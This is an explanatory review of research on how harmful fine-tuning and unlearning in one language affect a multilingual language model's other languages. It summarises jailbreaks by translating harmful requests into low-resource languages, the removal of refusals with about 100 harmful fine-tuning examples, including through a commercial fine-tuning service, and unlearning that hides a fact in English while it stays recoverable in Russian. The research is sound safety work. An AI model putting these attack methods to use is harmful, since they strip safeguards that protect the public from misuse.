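# How harmful fine-tuning and unlearning in one language affect a language model's other languages

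## How refusals and unlearning are trained into a multilingual model

A multilingual language model reads and writes several languages with one shared set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After the main training, developers often adjust the weights further to make the model refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data, which researchers call unlearning. Most research on either kind of training has used English. Because the languages share weights, a change trained in one can also appear in others (cross-lingual transfer), but it does not always do so. Experiments since 2023 have found that harmful training in one language tends to weaken refusals in many languages, while a fact unlearned in one language often remains available in another.

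*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) gives an example of harmful fine-tuning. Poppi, Yong and colleagues took two models that refuse most harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained each briefly on 100 English examples in which an assistant complies with such a request. Refusals broke down in English, as expected, but also in Hindi, Italian and Chinese, which were not in the training data. In Bengali, a relative of Hindi, Qwen-2's violation rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) rose from 9.0% to 40.0%.

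Unlearning facts in one language, by contrast, can leave them largely intact in another. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in English, Chinese and Russian, then unlearned some of those facts in English only. On a scale where 100 means fully correct answers, the English score fell from 97 to 4, so a test in English alone would have suggested that the facts were gone. The Russian score fell only from 87 to 83, a change smaller than its margin of error.

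### Refusals, and why further training can remove them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, more selective dataset. In instruction tuning, this dataset pairs requests with good replies, and the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare pairs of replies, developers train a second model to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give replies that the second model scores highly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use, and point out that adversarial prompts can get around it.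 Refusal training changes which reply the model is likely to give, but it isn't designed to delete the knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on.

Harmful fine-tuning uses the same training method with different data. For a request $x$ and a desired reply $y$, ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the reply. If the desired replies comply with harmful requests, the update raises the probability of complying. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how often a model refuses. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that compliance with harmful prompts rose four-fold in some settings.

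Full fine-tuning may move every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common economy. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ and discard $B$ and $A$. LoRA limits how complicated the change can be, but training in one language can still affect others because text in every language passes through the same $W'$.

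All of this requires access to the weights, or to a service that trains the model on a customer's behalf. A company that keeps its weights private can screen the data its customers submit, and Li and colleagues suggest that it could also unlearn hazardous knowledge after a customer's fine-tuning and before serving the resulting model. A developer that releases its weights can do neither, because users can train the model on their own machines with free software and remove its refusals without the developer seeing it.

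### What counts as forgetting

An unlearning experiment divides the data into a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. Both matter, because a model that answers every question with gibberish has lost the retain set along with the forget set.

The cleanest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This is too expensive to do routinely for a large model, but on a small scale it provides the right comparison, a retain-only oracle trained on the retain set and never on the forget set. The oracle is useful because a model rarely scores zero even on facts it was never trained on. For example, it may guess an author's language from her place of birth. If the unlearned model and the oracle both score 20, the test has found nothing left over. If the unlearned model scores 20 and the oracle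 scores 5, the 15-point difference is residual access, the part of the unlearned fact that a questioner can still obtain. Xiang and colleagues instead reported the drop from the score before unlearning, which measures how much the training changed but not how much remained.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the usual benchmark for such tests. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget a few of the authors. Inventing the authors lets the researcher control whether a model is trained on facts about them, and in which languages. Pretraining data could include text about a real novelist in forty languages, and no one could tell from which language a model had learned her birthplace or build an oracle that had never been trained on text about her. As a check, Xiang and colleagues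 confirmed that two models without TOFU training scored about as poorly on the questions as older models had when the benchmark first appeared.

They also had Gemini, Google's model, translate the English benchmark into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. This let them vary separately the language in which a model learns a fact (the learning language), the language in which it unlearns the fact, and the language in which it is questioned about the fact (the query language). When they taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts only in English, it scored 93 on English questions and 15 on Russian ones before any unlearning. A low Russian score afterwards would have been little evidence that the unlearning had carried over to Russian, which is why the opening example used a model that had learned the facts in Russian too.

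A correct answer in Russian may share few words with the reference answer, so Xiang and colleagues scored answers with a multilingual model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. An answer scored high only if it and the reference answer implied each other. Human annotators agreed with these scores 89% of the time. They agreed with a common word-overlap measure on only 62 to 68% of answers in the three languages where the researchers tried it.

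An inherent limitation of TOFU is that models learn its facts through brief fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently to unlearning.

### The unlearning objectives

Most methods fine-tune the model on a sum of two terms:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, J_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Training makes $J$ as small as possible. The forget term penalises the model for producing the unwanted answers, the retain term penalises it for changing its behaviour on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. To unlearn in several languages at once, Xiang and colleagues averaged this sum over those languages. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

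Gradient ascent is the simplest. It runs ordinary training backwards:

$$J_{\text{GA}} = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the true answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Making this sum smaller makes the true answer less probable. Because the logarithm has no lower bound, training can still improve the objective by making an already very unlikely answer even less likely, and each further update changes weights that the model needs for other things. The retain term has to preserve the model's other abilities.

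Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake. It compares the current model with a frozen reference model:

$$J_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where the constant $\beta$ controls how sharply the multiplier changes with $r$. When the answer is equally likely under both models, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. As the answer becomes much less likely than under the reference, the multiplier shrinks towards zero, and so do the updates. The reference is normally the model just before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues instead used the base model, which had not been trained on the invented authors, so the updates weaken once the answer is about as unlikely as it would be under a model that had never learned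 it.

Neither method specifies what the model should say in place of the old answer, and it may well make something up. Preference training towards "I don't know" supplies the replacement. Each forget question comes with a preferred reply $y^+$, such as "I'm not sure", and a dispreferred reply $y^-$, the true answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers also use to train helpfulness and refusals, then minimises

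$$J_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model moves towards the preferred reply and away from the other one, relative to the reference. (Delete the $y^+$ term and what remains is NPO, up to a constant.) Xiang and colleagues made this their main method. They drew the preferred replies from a pool of 100 phrasings, translated for each language, so that the model would not simply learn one stock sentence. One can see why the method invites suspicion. It teaches the model to decline a question, much as refusal training does, and a model can decline while the fact sits untouched in its weights. Researchers call that suppression, as opposed to erasure, where the knowledge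 itself is gone.

### WMDP and RMU

The standard benchmark for unlearning real hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built from 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions deliberately test knowledge that is related to the dangerous material or leads up to it, rather than the material itself, and specialists removed anything they judged too sensitive to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background to help a malicious user, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since it may know separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan. No retain-only oracle exists for this benchmark, because the knowledge comes from pretraining and building an oracle would mean repeating pretraining without the hazardous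 texts.

The same researchers proposed a method to go with the benchmark. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's answers and works on its activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. At one chosen layer, for each token $t$, RMU minimises averages of

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

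with a weight on the retain term. The vectors $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the activations of the model in training and of its frozen original. The vector $u$ points in a random direction fixed at the start, and $c$ makes it large. On hazardous text, then, RMU drives the activations towards the same meaningless vector whatever the text is about, and the later layers can do little with them. On ordinary text (Wikipedia articles, in these experiments) it holds the activations where they were. Only three adjacent layers change.

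RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions. Accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations. These did little better than chance, which they took as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge, though they conceded that a method which changes three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They did not run unlearning on the chemistry questions because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

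### Three stages of multilingual processing

Whether training in English also changes a model's behavior in Russian should depend on which layers the training alters. In the prevailing view, a multilingual model's layers work in three stages. The early layers process the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that the languages largely share, and the late layers turn that meaning back into words of the output language.

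Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the picture by training small models of their own on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up anything from 20% to 90% of the text. They then broke each model's internal computation into features, units that respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, and scored each feature by how evenly its activity spread over the five languages. The score is an entropy:

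$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that falls on language $l$. After rescaling, a feature that responds to one language scores 0 and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained on no English at all had the same profile. This counts against an older and simpler idea, that such models translate everything into English internally, although Harrasse and colleagues allow that a model with mostly English training may still lean that way. In a 4-layer model the pattern was missing. The late stage has some causal support too, since they could suppress one output language and substitute another by altering a small set of features in the final layers.

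Features that respond to several languages might still play no part in producing the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, addressed this by changing a model's activations directly. They had EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, translate the word "mill" between several pairs of languages, and averaged its activations. Then, while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French, they overwrote its activations with that average. If the average carries a meaning independent of language, the model should write "moulin", the French word for mill, and it can do so. Across 256 pairs of nouns, the model translated transplanted meanings correctly at least as often as it did in ordinary translation, for most combinations of languages. The shared representation appeared early in training, and how well a language connected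 to it depended on that language's share of the training data.

Audio models show a cruder sign of the same thing. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) finds the word nearest to each middle-layer activation while a model processes English recordings. That word is English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5% of the time, which suggests that middle layers shared across languages may still favor some languages over others.

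This is decent evidence of a shared middle for everyday concepts, but it comes mostly from small models, and Körner and colleagues tested only single nouns. None of these experiments covered refusals or whether a model retains a fact after unlearning, so a shared middle for either is a hypothesis.

This account predicts that a change to the shared middle layers should reach every language, though it should have a weaker effect on languages that connect to those layers poorly. These will often be low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A change near the output should stay in the language that received the training. On this reading, the loss of refusals in Hindi suggests a change in the middle layers, where a refusal direction common to many languages might lie, while the survival of the fact in Russian suggests a change in the late layers. Xiang and colleagues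 argue that if unlearning acts only on the late layers, the knowledge may come back when somebody asks in another language, and that changing the shared middle would give a materially stronger guarantee. Among the training objectives, only RMU fixes in advance where the change is made. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO specify which answers should become less likely, and training can achieve that in any layer.

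## Refusals outside English, and the first attack to cross languages (2023)

Two results published in the autumn of 2023 seemed hard to reconcile. Refusals trained mostly in English were weaker in other languages, especially those with little text online. Yet a small amount of harmful fine-tuning in English removed refusals in other languages almost completely. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, and the gap in refusals between languages has since changed.

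### Harmful requests in translation

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages and gave them to GPT-4. Human annotators labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. In the eight languages with more text available, the rate stayed below 15%. The paper's headline figure of 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any one of four low-resource languages, so it isn't the success rate for any single language.

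Machine translation can garble a request, so Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. Researchers still use the resulting benchmark, MultiJail. ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English prompts, but in the three low-resource languages their rates of unsafe answers averaged 14.9% and 10.2%, respectively. Yong's and Deng's teams tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and found similar rates, 13.3% and 12.7%, although their prompts and translation methods differed. Their averages for each resource group are not comparable, because Yong's team counts Bengali as a mid-resource language and Deng's counts it as low-resource. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that four widely used models were all less safe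 outside English on XSafety, a third benchmark from the same autumn.

Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to models learning many languages in pretraining but then receiving safety training mainly in English. If that were the whole explanation, translating the safety data should close the gap.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested safety training on Llama-2-7B. Before any refusal training, 77.4% of the base model's relevant answers to harmful prompts were harmful in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones, a gap of only three points. Fine-tuning on equal amounts of safety data in five languages of each kind lowered the rate to 57.4% in the high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning did worse, at 66.0% and 78.0%. One reason may be that the reward model, which scores replies during such training,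 picked the better of two replies 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time, about chance, in low-resource ones. Training on a single low-resource language did not help, even in that language.

Shen and colleagues concluded that the problem starts in pretraining, where the model sees too little of these languages for safety training to build on. That is plausible, but their direct test of it is weak. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change.

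### Looking safe by failing to understand

The harmful rates that Shen and colleagues report exclude irrelevant answers, which were very common in low-resource languages. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B gave relevant answers to 90.8% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 36.8% in low-resource ones. Of those relevant answers, 35.6% were harmful in high-resource languages and 57.0% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these averages suggests that the model gave harmful answers to roughly 32% of all prompts in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, so low-resource languages look safer by this measure even though refusals were weaker in them.

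The GPT-4 results can mislead in the same way. GPT-4 engaged with harmful requests less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but it refused only 5% of the Hmong requests. Two-thirds of its answers to the Hmong requests were unclear, often because it named the language, translated the request or produced nonsense.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, use the term "safety-by-failure" for a model that avoids unsafe answers because it doesn't understand the requests. They gave three models that process both text and images harmful requests in 12 languages, either as text or as writing inside a picture. Two of the models, PALO and Parrot, had acquired most of their multilingual ability in a late round of fine-tuning, and they produced fewer unsafe answers in languages they handled badly. They also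 rarely refused in those languages, so they had mostly misunderstood the requests rather than recognised them as harmful. When the request was inside a picture, they could read it in English but seldom in other scripts.

By contrast, Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data at every stage of its training, refused a substantial share of requests in every language and was safest in English. Its unsafe rates were highest in the languages where PALO and Parrot had looked safest. Malik and colleagues attribute PALO and Parrot's apparent safety to late, shallow multilingual training. The three models differ in too many other ways to establish that cause, but counting refusals separately shows that a model can have a low unsafe rate without refusing. Such a model could become more dangerous in a language as its comprehension improves.

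Researchers have begun to measure comprehension directly. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports off-target answers alongside successful attacks, because only together do they show the overall disadvantage of low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests whether models understood each harmful request by having them summarise it in English. In lower-resource languages, models with 3 to 14 billion weights gave harmful answers to roughly 70% of the requests they had understood and to between 54% and 64% of the others. The test is evidently crude, since models that failed it still gave harmful answers more than half the time. *Minionese* (2026) checks only that an answer is fluent and in an expected language, so it would not detect a fluent answer to the wrong question.

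*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, both understood requests well and resisted attacks in all three languages studied.

### The refusal gap in 2026

We can no longer assume that English is the best-protected language in large commercial models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, with ten answers to each prompt. GPT models still often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues found few signs that Grok's safe answers came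 from failing to understand the prompt, and correcting for these cases changed its rates by less than one percentage point.

The reversal is narrower than the count of 22 suggests, because a configuration is one model at one sampling setting, so the same model can appear four times. Many of the models were also small, cheap versions such as GPT-4o mini, and developers have been able to train against MultiJail since 2023. On a different benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The language in which a model is least safe may therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model.

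The older pattern persists in open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports failures in leading open models that English tests miss, and further failures that appear only when the prompts are adapted to local culture. A much smaller test, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). A small automatic classifier labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers that produced the highest rate.

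Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the gap inside open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They worked with the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations whose removal stops refusals and whose addition causes them. To estimate it, they took the average activation on harmful English prompts and subtracted the average on safe ones, which gives a vector $r_{\text{en}}$. The same subtraction in another language gives $r_\ell$. They then calculated how much of the English signal survives:

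$$\text{retained component} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}}$$

A score of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language shift the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Oppong and colleagues report scores for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models. For literal translations, eleven of the twelve scores were below 10%, and six of them were negative. The other score, for Swahili in Llama, was 27%.

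These scores measure activations, not how often a model refuses. A low score could mean that the model recognises harm without acting on it, or that it can't follow the prompt. Oppong and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because literal and culturally adapted versions of the prompts shifted the activations in nearly the same direction. But two versions of a request in the same language would probably do that anyway, and the calculation subtracts the same average from both. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports their explanation more directly. It found that harmful and harmless prompts can be told apart by their activations in languages where refusal still fails.

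### Removing refusals with 100 examples

The other discovery of autumn 2023 was that very little fine-tuning can undo refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then gave them 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Ten examples raised the share of answers scored 5 from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. With 100 examples, the shares were 91.8% and 80.0%. Qi and colleagues took this to suggest that safety training changes a model only superficially.

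The attack also worked without access to the weights. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose screening at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Adding 100 examples of refusals to the training data reduced the worst-score share from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its level before fine-tuning. The share also rose after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

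Qi and colleagues worked in English. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the damage would spread. They fine-tuned eight open models from five organisations on 100 English examples, each a single harmful question with an answer. They then tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that were absent from the training data. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 25.5% before fine-tuning and were at least 98% for every model afterwards. Average scores on six tests of general ability fell by at most one point. The effect also carried over to conversations, and in 28 of 30 dialogues the model was still giving unsafe answers on the second turn.

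Yang and colleagues then translated the 200 questions into Chinese and French and put them to two of the models, Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat and Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan. Neither had seen any Chinese or French in the harmful fine-tuning. The violation rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 0.0 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
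| Llama 2, after | 99.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 |
| Baichuan 2, before | 19.0 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| Baichuan 2, after | 99.5 | 88.0 | 97.0 |

In the Llama rows, Meta's safety training had left the model with no violations in English but violations on almost a fifth of the questions in the other two languages. Fine-tuning on one hundred English examples then broke its refusals in all three, so removing safety in English carried over to the other languages better than adding it had.

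The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two kinds of experiment mostly used different languages. Yang and colleagues tested the attack in Chinese and French, which have plenty of text and in which Llama 2 had refused about 80% of harmful questions beforehand. They did not test it in languages such as Zulu and Hausa, to which refusals carried over worst. Removing refusals may also be easier than teaching them. Llama 2's base model had answered harmful prompts at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages, so an attack may only need to restore that behaviour, while safety training has to teach a new behaviour in languages the model knows less well. And if refusals in several languages depend on a shared internal mechanism, damaging it in English would damage them all. Tests on two models in two well-resourced languages could not settle any of this, and Poppi and colleagues extended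 the test to more languages the following year.

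## Harmful examples in one language weaken safety in others (2024 to 2025)

In October 2024 Poppi and colleagues reported attacks across nine languages and tried to find the weights responsible. They claimed to be the first to show that a fine-tuning attack crosses languages, and kept the claim when they published the paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. Yang and colleagues had reported their Chinese and French results a year earlier. The later work added harmful training in languages other than English, tests in languages with less text, such as Bengali and Tagalog, and a specific explanation for the transfer.

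### One training language, nine test languages

Poppi and colleagues took their 100 harmful examples from a public English dataset and machine-translated them into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog, so that they could run the same attack in each language separately. They tested the models on MultiJail and on Aya Red-teaming, a multilingual set of about a thousand harmful prompts.

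Two automatic judges evaluated every answer: Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, and Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger general model. An answer counted as a violation only if both judged it harmful. This rule reduces false alarms, but it can miss a violation in Bengali if either judge handles Bengali poorly. The violation rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

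For Qwen-2, the violation rates before and after the English attack were, in per cent:

| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| After English fine-tuning | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.5 |

English fine-tuning had the same effect on Llama-3.1, raising its violation rate from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali and from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic. Fine-tuning attacks in other languages also raised violation rates across the languages tested.

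These rates are well below the 88% to 99.5% that Yang's team found, but the two experiments used different models, prompts and judges, so the gap doesn't show that newer models resist the attack better. Comparing languages within each model is more useful. Safety training had carried over poorly to languages with little text, but the attack carried over to Bengali almost as strongly as to Italian in Llama-3.1, and somewhat less strongly in Qwen-2.

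Part of Qwen-2's shortfall in Bengali may come from lost ability, since a model that has become worse at Bengali may also be worse at giving a harmful answer in it. Poppi and colleagues tested the models on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and concluded that the models had kept their ability to answer questions. That conclusion is fair for Llama-3.1, whose scores in English, French, Hindi and Tagalog changed by little more than a point. But Qwen-2's Bengali score fell from 50.5% to 42.0%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. It fell by about as much when the harmful training was in Italian or Chinese.

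*TamperBench* (2026), a suite of stress tests for models whose weights users can alter, cites this result as its reason for including a harmful fine-tuning attack in French. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* applies the original study's design to a broader failure, in which training on narrowly harmful text makes a model misbehave in general. It fine-tunes the small multilingual Tiny Aya models in English and tests them in eight languages. The pattern is less regular when the training data is harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* finds that the outcome then depends heavily on both the training language and the test language.

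### Locating the weights that matter

Poppi and colleagues proposed that the attack crosses languages because the information behind refusals is language-agnostic, meaning that the same weights serve every language. To test this, they devised Safety Information Localization (SIL), a method for finding which weights matter for refusals in each language.

SIL starts from two versions of the same model, one before the attack, with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and one after it, with weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. It also needs a few harmful requests with compliant answers, which serve as calibration data. For each weight $i$, the importance score is

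$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,(\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{\text{pre},i})\cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_{\text{pre},i}}\,\right|$$

where $L(x)$ is the original model's loss on a calibration example $x$, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer improbable. The bracket is how far the attack moved the weight. The derivative is how sensitive the loss is to that weight. Their product estimates how much the loss changed because this one weight moved, and SIL averages its size over the calibration examples.

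If the attack moved one weight by 0.002 and the loss has a slope of 5 with respect to that weight, its score is 0.002 × 5 = 0.01. Another weight that moved five times as far, by 0.01, but has a slope of only 0.1 scores 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a tenth as much. The 20% of weights with the highest scores form a mask, which is a list of the weights that SIL counts as important.

To test a mask, Poppi and colleagues copied the weights it selected from the attacked model into the original one. They compared SIL with two simpler scores. One uses only the distance a weight moved, and the other, called SNIP, multiplies the slope by the weight's original value and does not take the attack into account. SIL needed fewer weights than either to make the original model unsafe. With 20% of the weights copied, the violation rate on English prompts was similar to that of the fully attacked model.

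Based on this comparison, the paper's abstract says that changing 20% of the weights can break safety "across all languages", but the comparison used English prompts. The evidence for other languages comes from a different transplant, which had a smaller effect.

### How much the masks overlap

The calibration examples need not be in the language of the attack. One can fine-tune a model on harmful English, then run SIL with Italian examples to find which of the changed weights matter most for harmful answers in Italian. Poppi and colleagues did this in five languages for each attacked model and measured how far the masks agreed. Their measure, the Shared Information Ratio, is the number of weights common to the masks divided by the size of one mask:

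$$\text{SIR} = \frac{|\gamma_1 \cap \gamma_2 \cap \dots|}{k}$$

where each $\gamma$ is a mask and $k$ is the number of weights in it. In a toy model with 100 weights, each mask contains 20. If the English and Italian masks have 14 weights in common, the ratio is 14/20, or 70%. Two random masks would have about four weights in common, or 20%.

A fairer comparison than random masks is a benign one, which uses ordinary instructions in place of harmful ones. If the harmful masks in two languages overlap more with each other than the harmful and benign masks do in a single language, then what they have in common is perhaps something about safety. The overlaps were, in per cent:

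| Model | Language of the attack | Two languages | All five languages | Harmful and benign, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | English | 61.5 to 90.5 | 45.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-2 | Italian | 54.3 to 83.4 | 44.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen-2 | Chinese | 50.4 to 84.6 | 40.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | English | 98.9 | 97.9 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | French | 67.2 to 69.3 | 59.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | Hindi | 66.7 to 71.2 | 57.0 | 50.8 |

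Every harmful pair overlaps more than the benign baseline, and Poppi and colleagues conclude that language-agnostic safety weights exist. The Chinese attack on Qwen-2 looks like the weakest case, at 40.7% against 36.9%, but the first figure is the overlap of five masks and the second is the overlap of only two. Adding a mask can't increase an overlap, and five random masks would share just 0.16% of their weights ($0.2^4$), whereas two would share 20%. The 40.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the small margin suggests. The proper baseline would be the overlap of five benign masks, one for each language, which the published tables don't include.

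The formula creates a more serious problem, because all five harmful masks for an attacked model use the same $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ and only the slopes differ between languages. A weight that the attack barely changed will score low in every language, and one that it changed a lot will tend to score high in every language, so the masks would overlap by more than 20% even if the slopes were unrelated. Poppi and colleagues describe the benign baseline as the overlap after harmful and benign fine-tuning in the same language. The benign mask therefore seems to come from a separate training run with its own weight changes, so the baseline would not be raised in the same way.

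The English attack on Llama-3.1 gives some reason to worry about this. The English mask overlapped by 98.9% with each of the French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog masks. Poppi and colleagues suggest that Llama models represent concepts in a space that lies closer to English than to other languages. That might explain a high overlap, but it's less clear why four such different languages would give the same figure to one decimal place. If the attack had appreciably changed only a limited set of weights, every language's mask would have had to come from that set.

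One could distinguish between the two explanations by attacking one copy of a model in English and another in Italian, then comparing the first copy's English mask with the second copy's Italian mask. A large overlap would mean that two independent attacks had changed the same important weights. Without that comparison, the ratios are only suggestive evidence that the weights hold safety information common to all languages.

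### Transplants, and what happens when the weights are frozen

The transplants test the claim more directly because they measure the model's behavior. When Poppi and colleagues copied only the weights common to two languages' masks into the original model, its violation rate on English prompts rose to about that of the fully attacked model. Copying the benign weights left it safe. So the located weights are related to refusals specifically, at least in English.

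They then transplanted only the weights common to all five languages and tested the result in each language. For the English attack on Qwen-2, these shared weights made up 45.8% of a mask that covers 20% of the weights, or roughly 9% of the model. The transplant raised the violation rate to 31.7% in English, compared with 50.8% after the full attack, and to 22.5% in Italian, 20.0% in Chinese, 29.8% in Bengali and 23.8% in Arabic. It reproduced between 37% (Italian) and 67% (Bengali) of the full attack's increase in violation rate over the original model.

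This is good evidence that a modest set of weights, changed by training in English alone, weakens refusals in five languages. But these weights do not account for a third to almost two thirds of the attack's effect. That part could depend on weights specific to one language, on weights shared by some languages but not all, or on how the changes combine.

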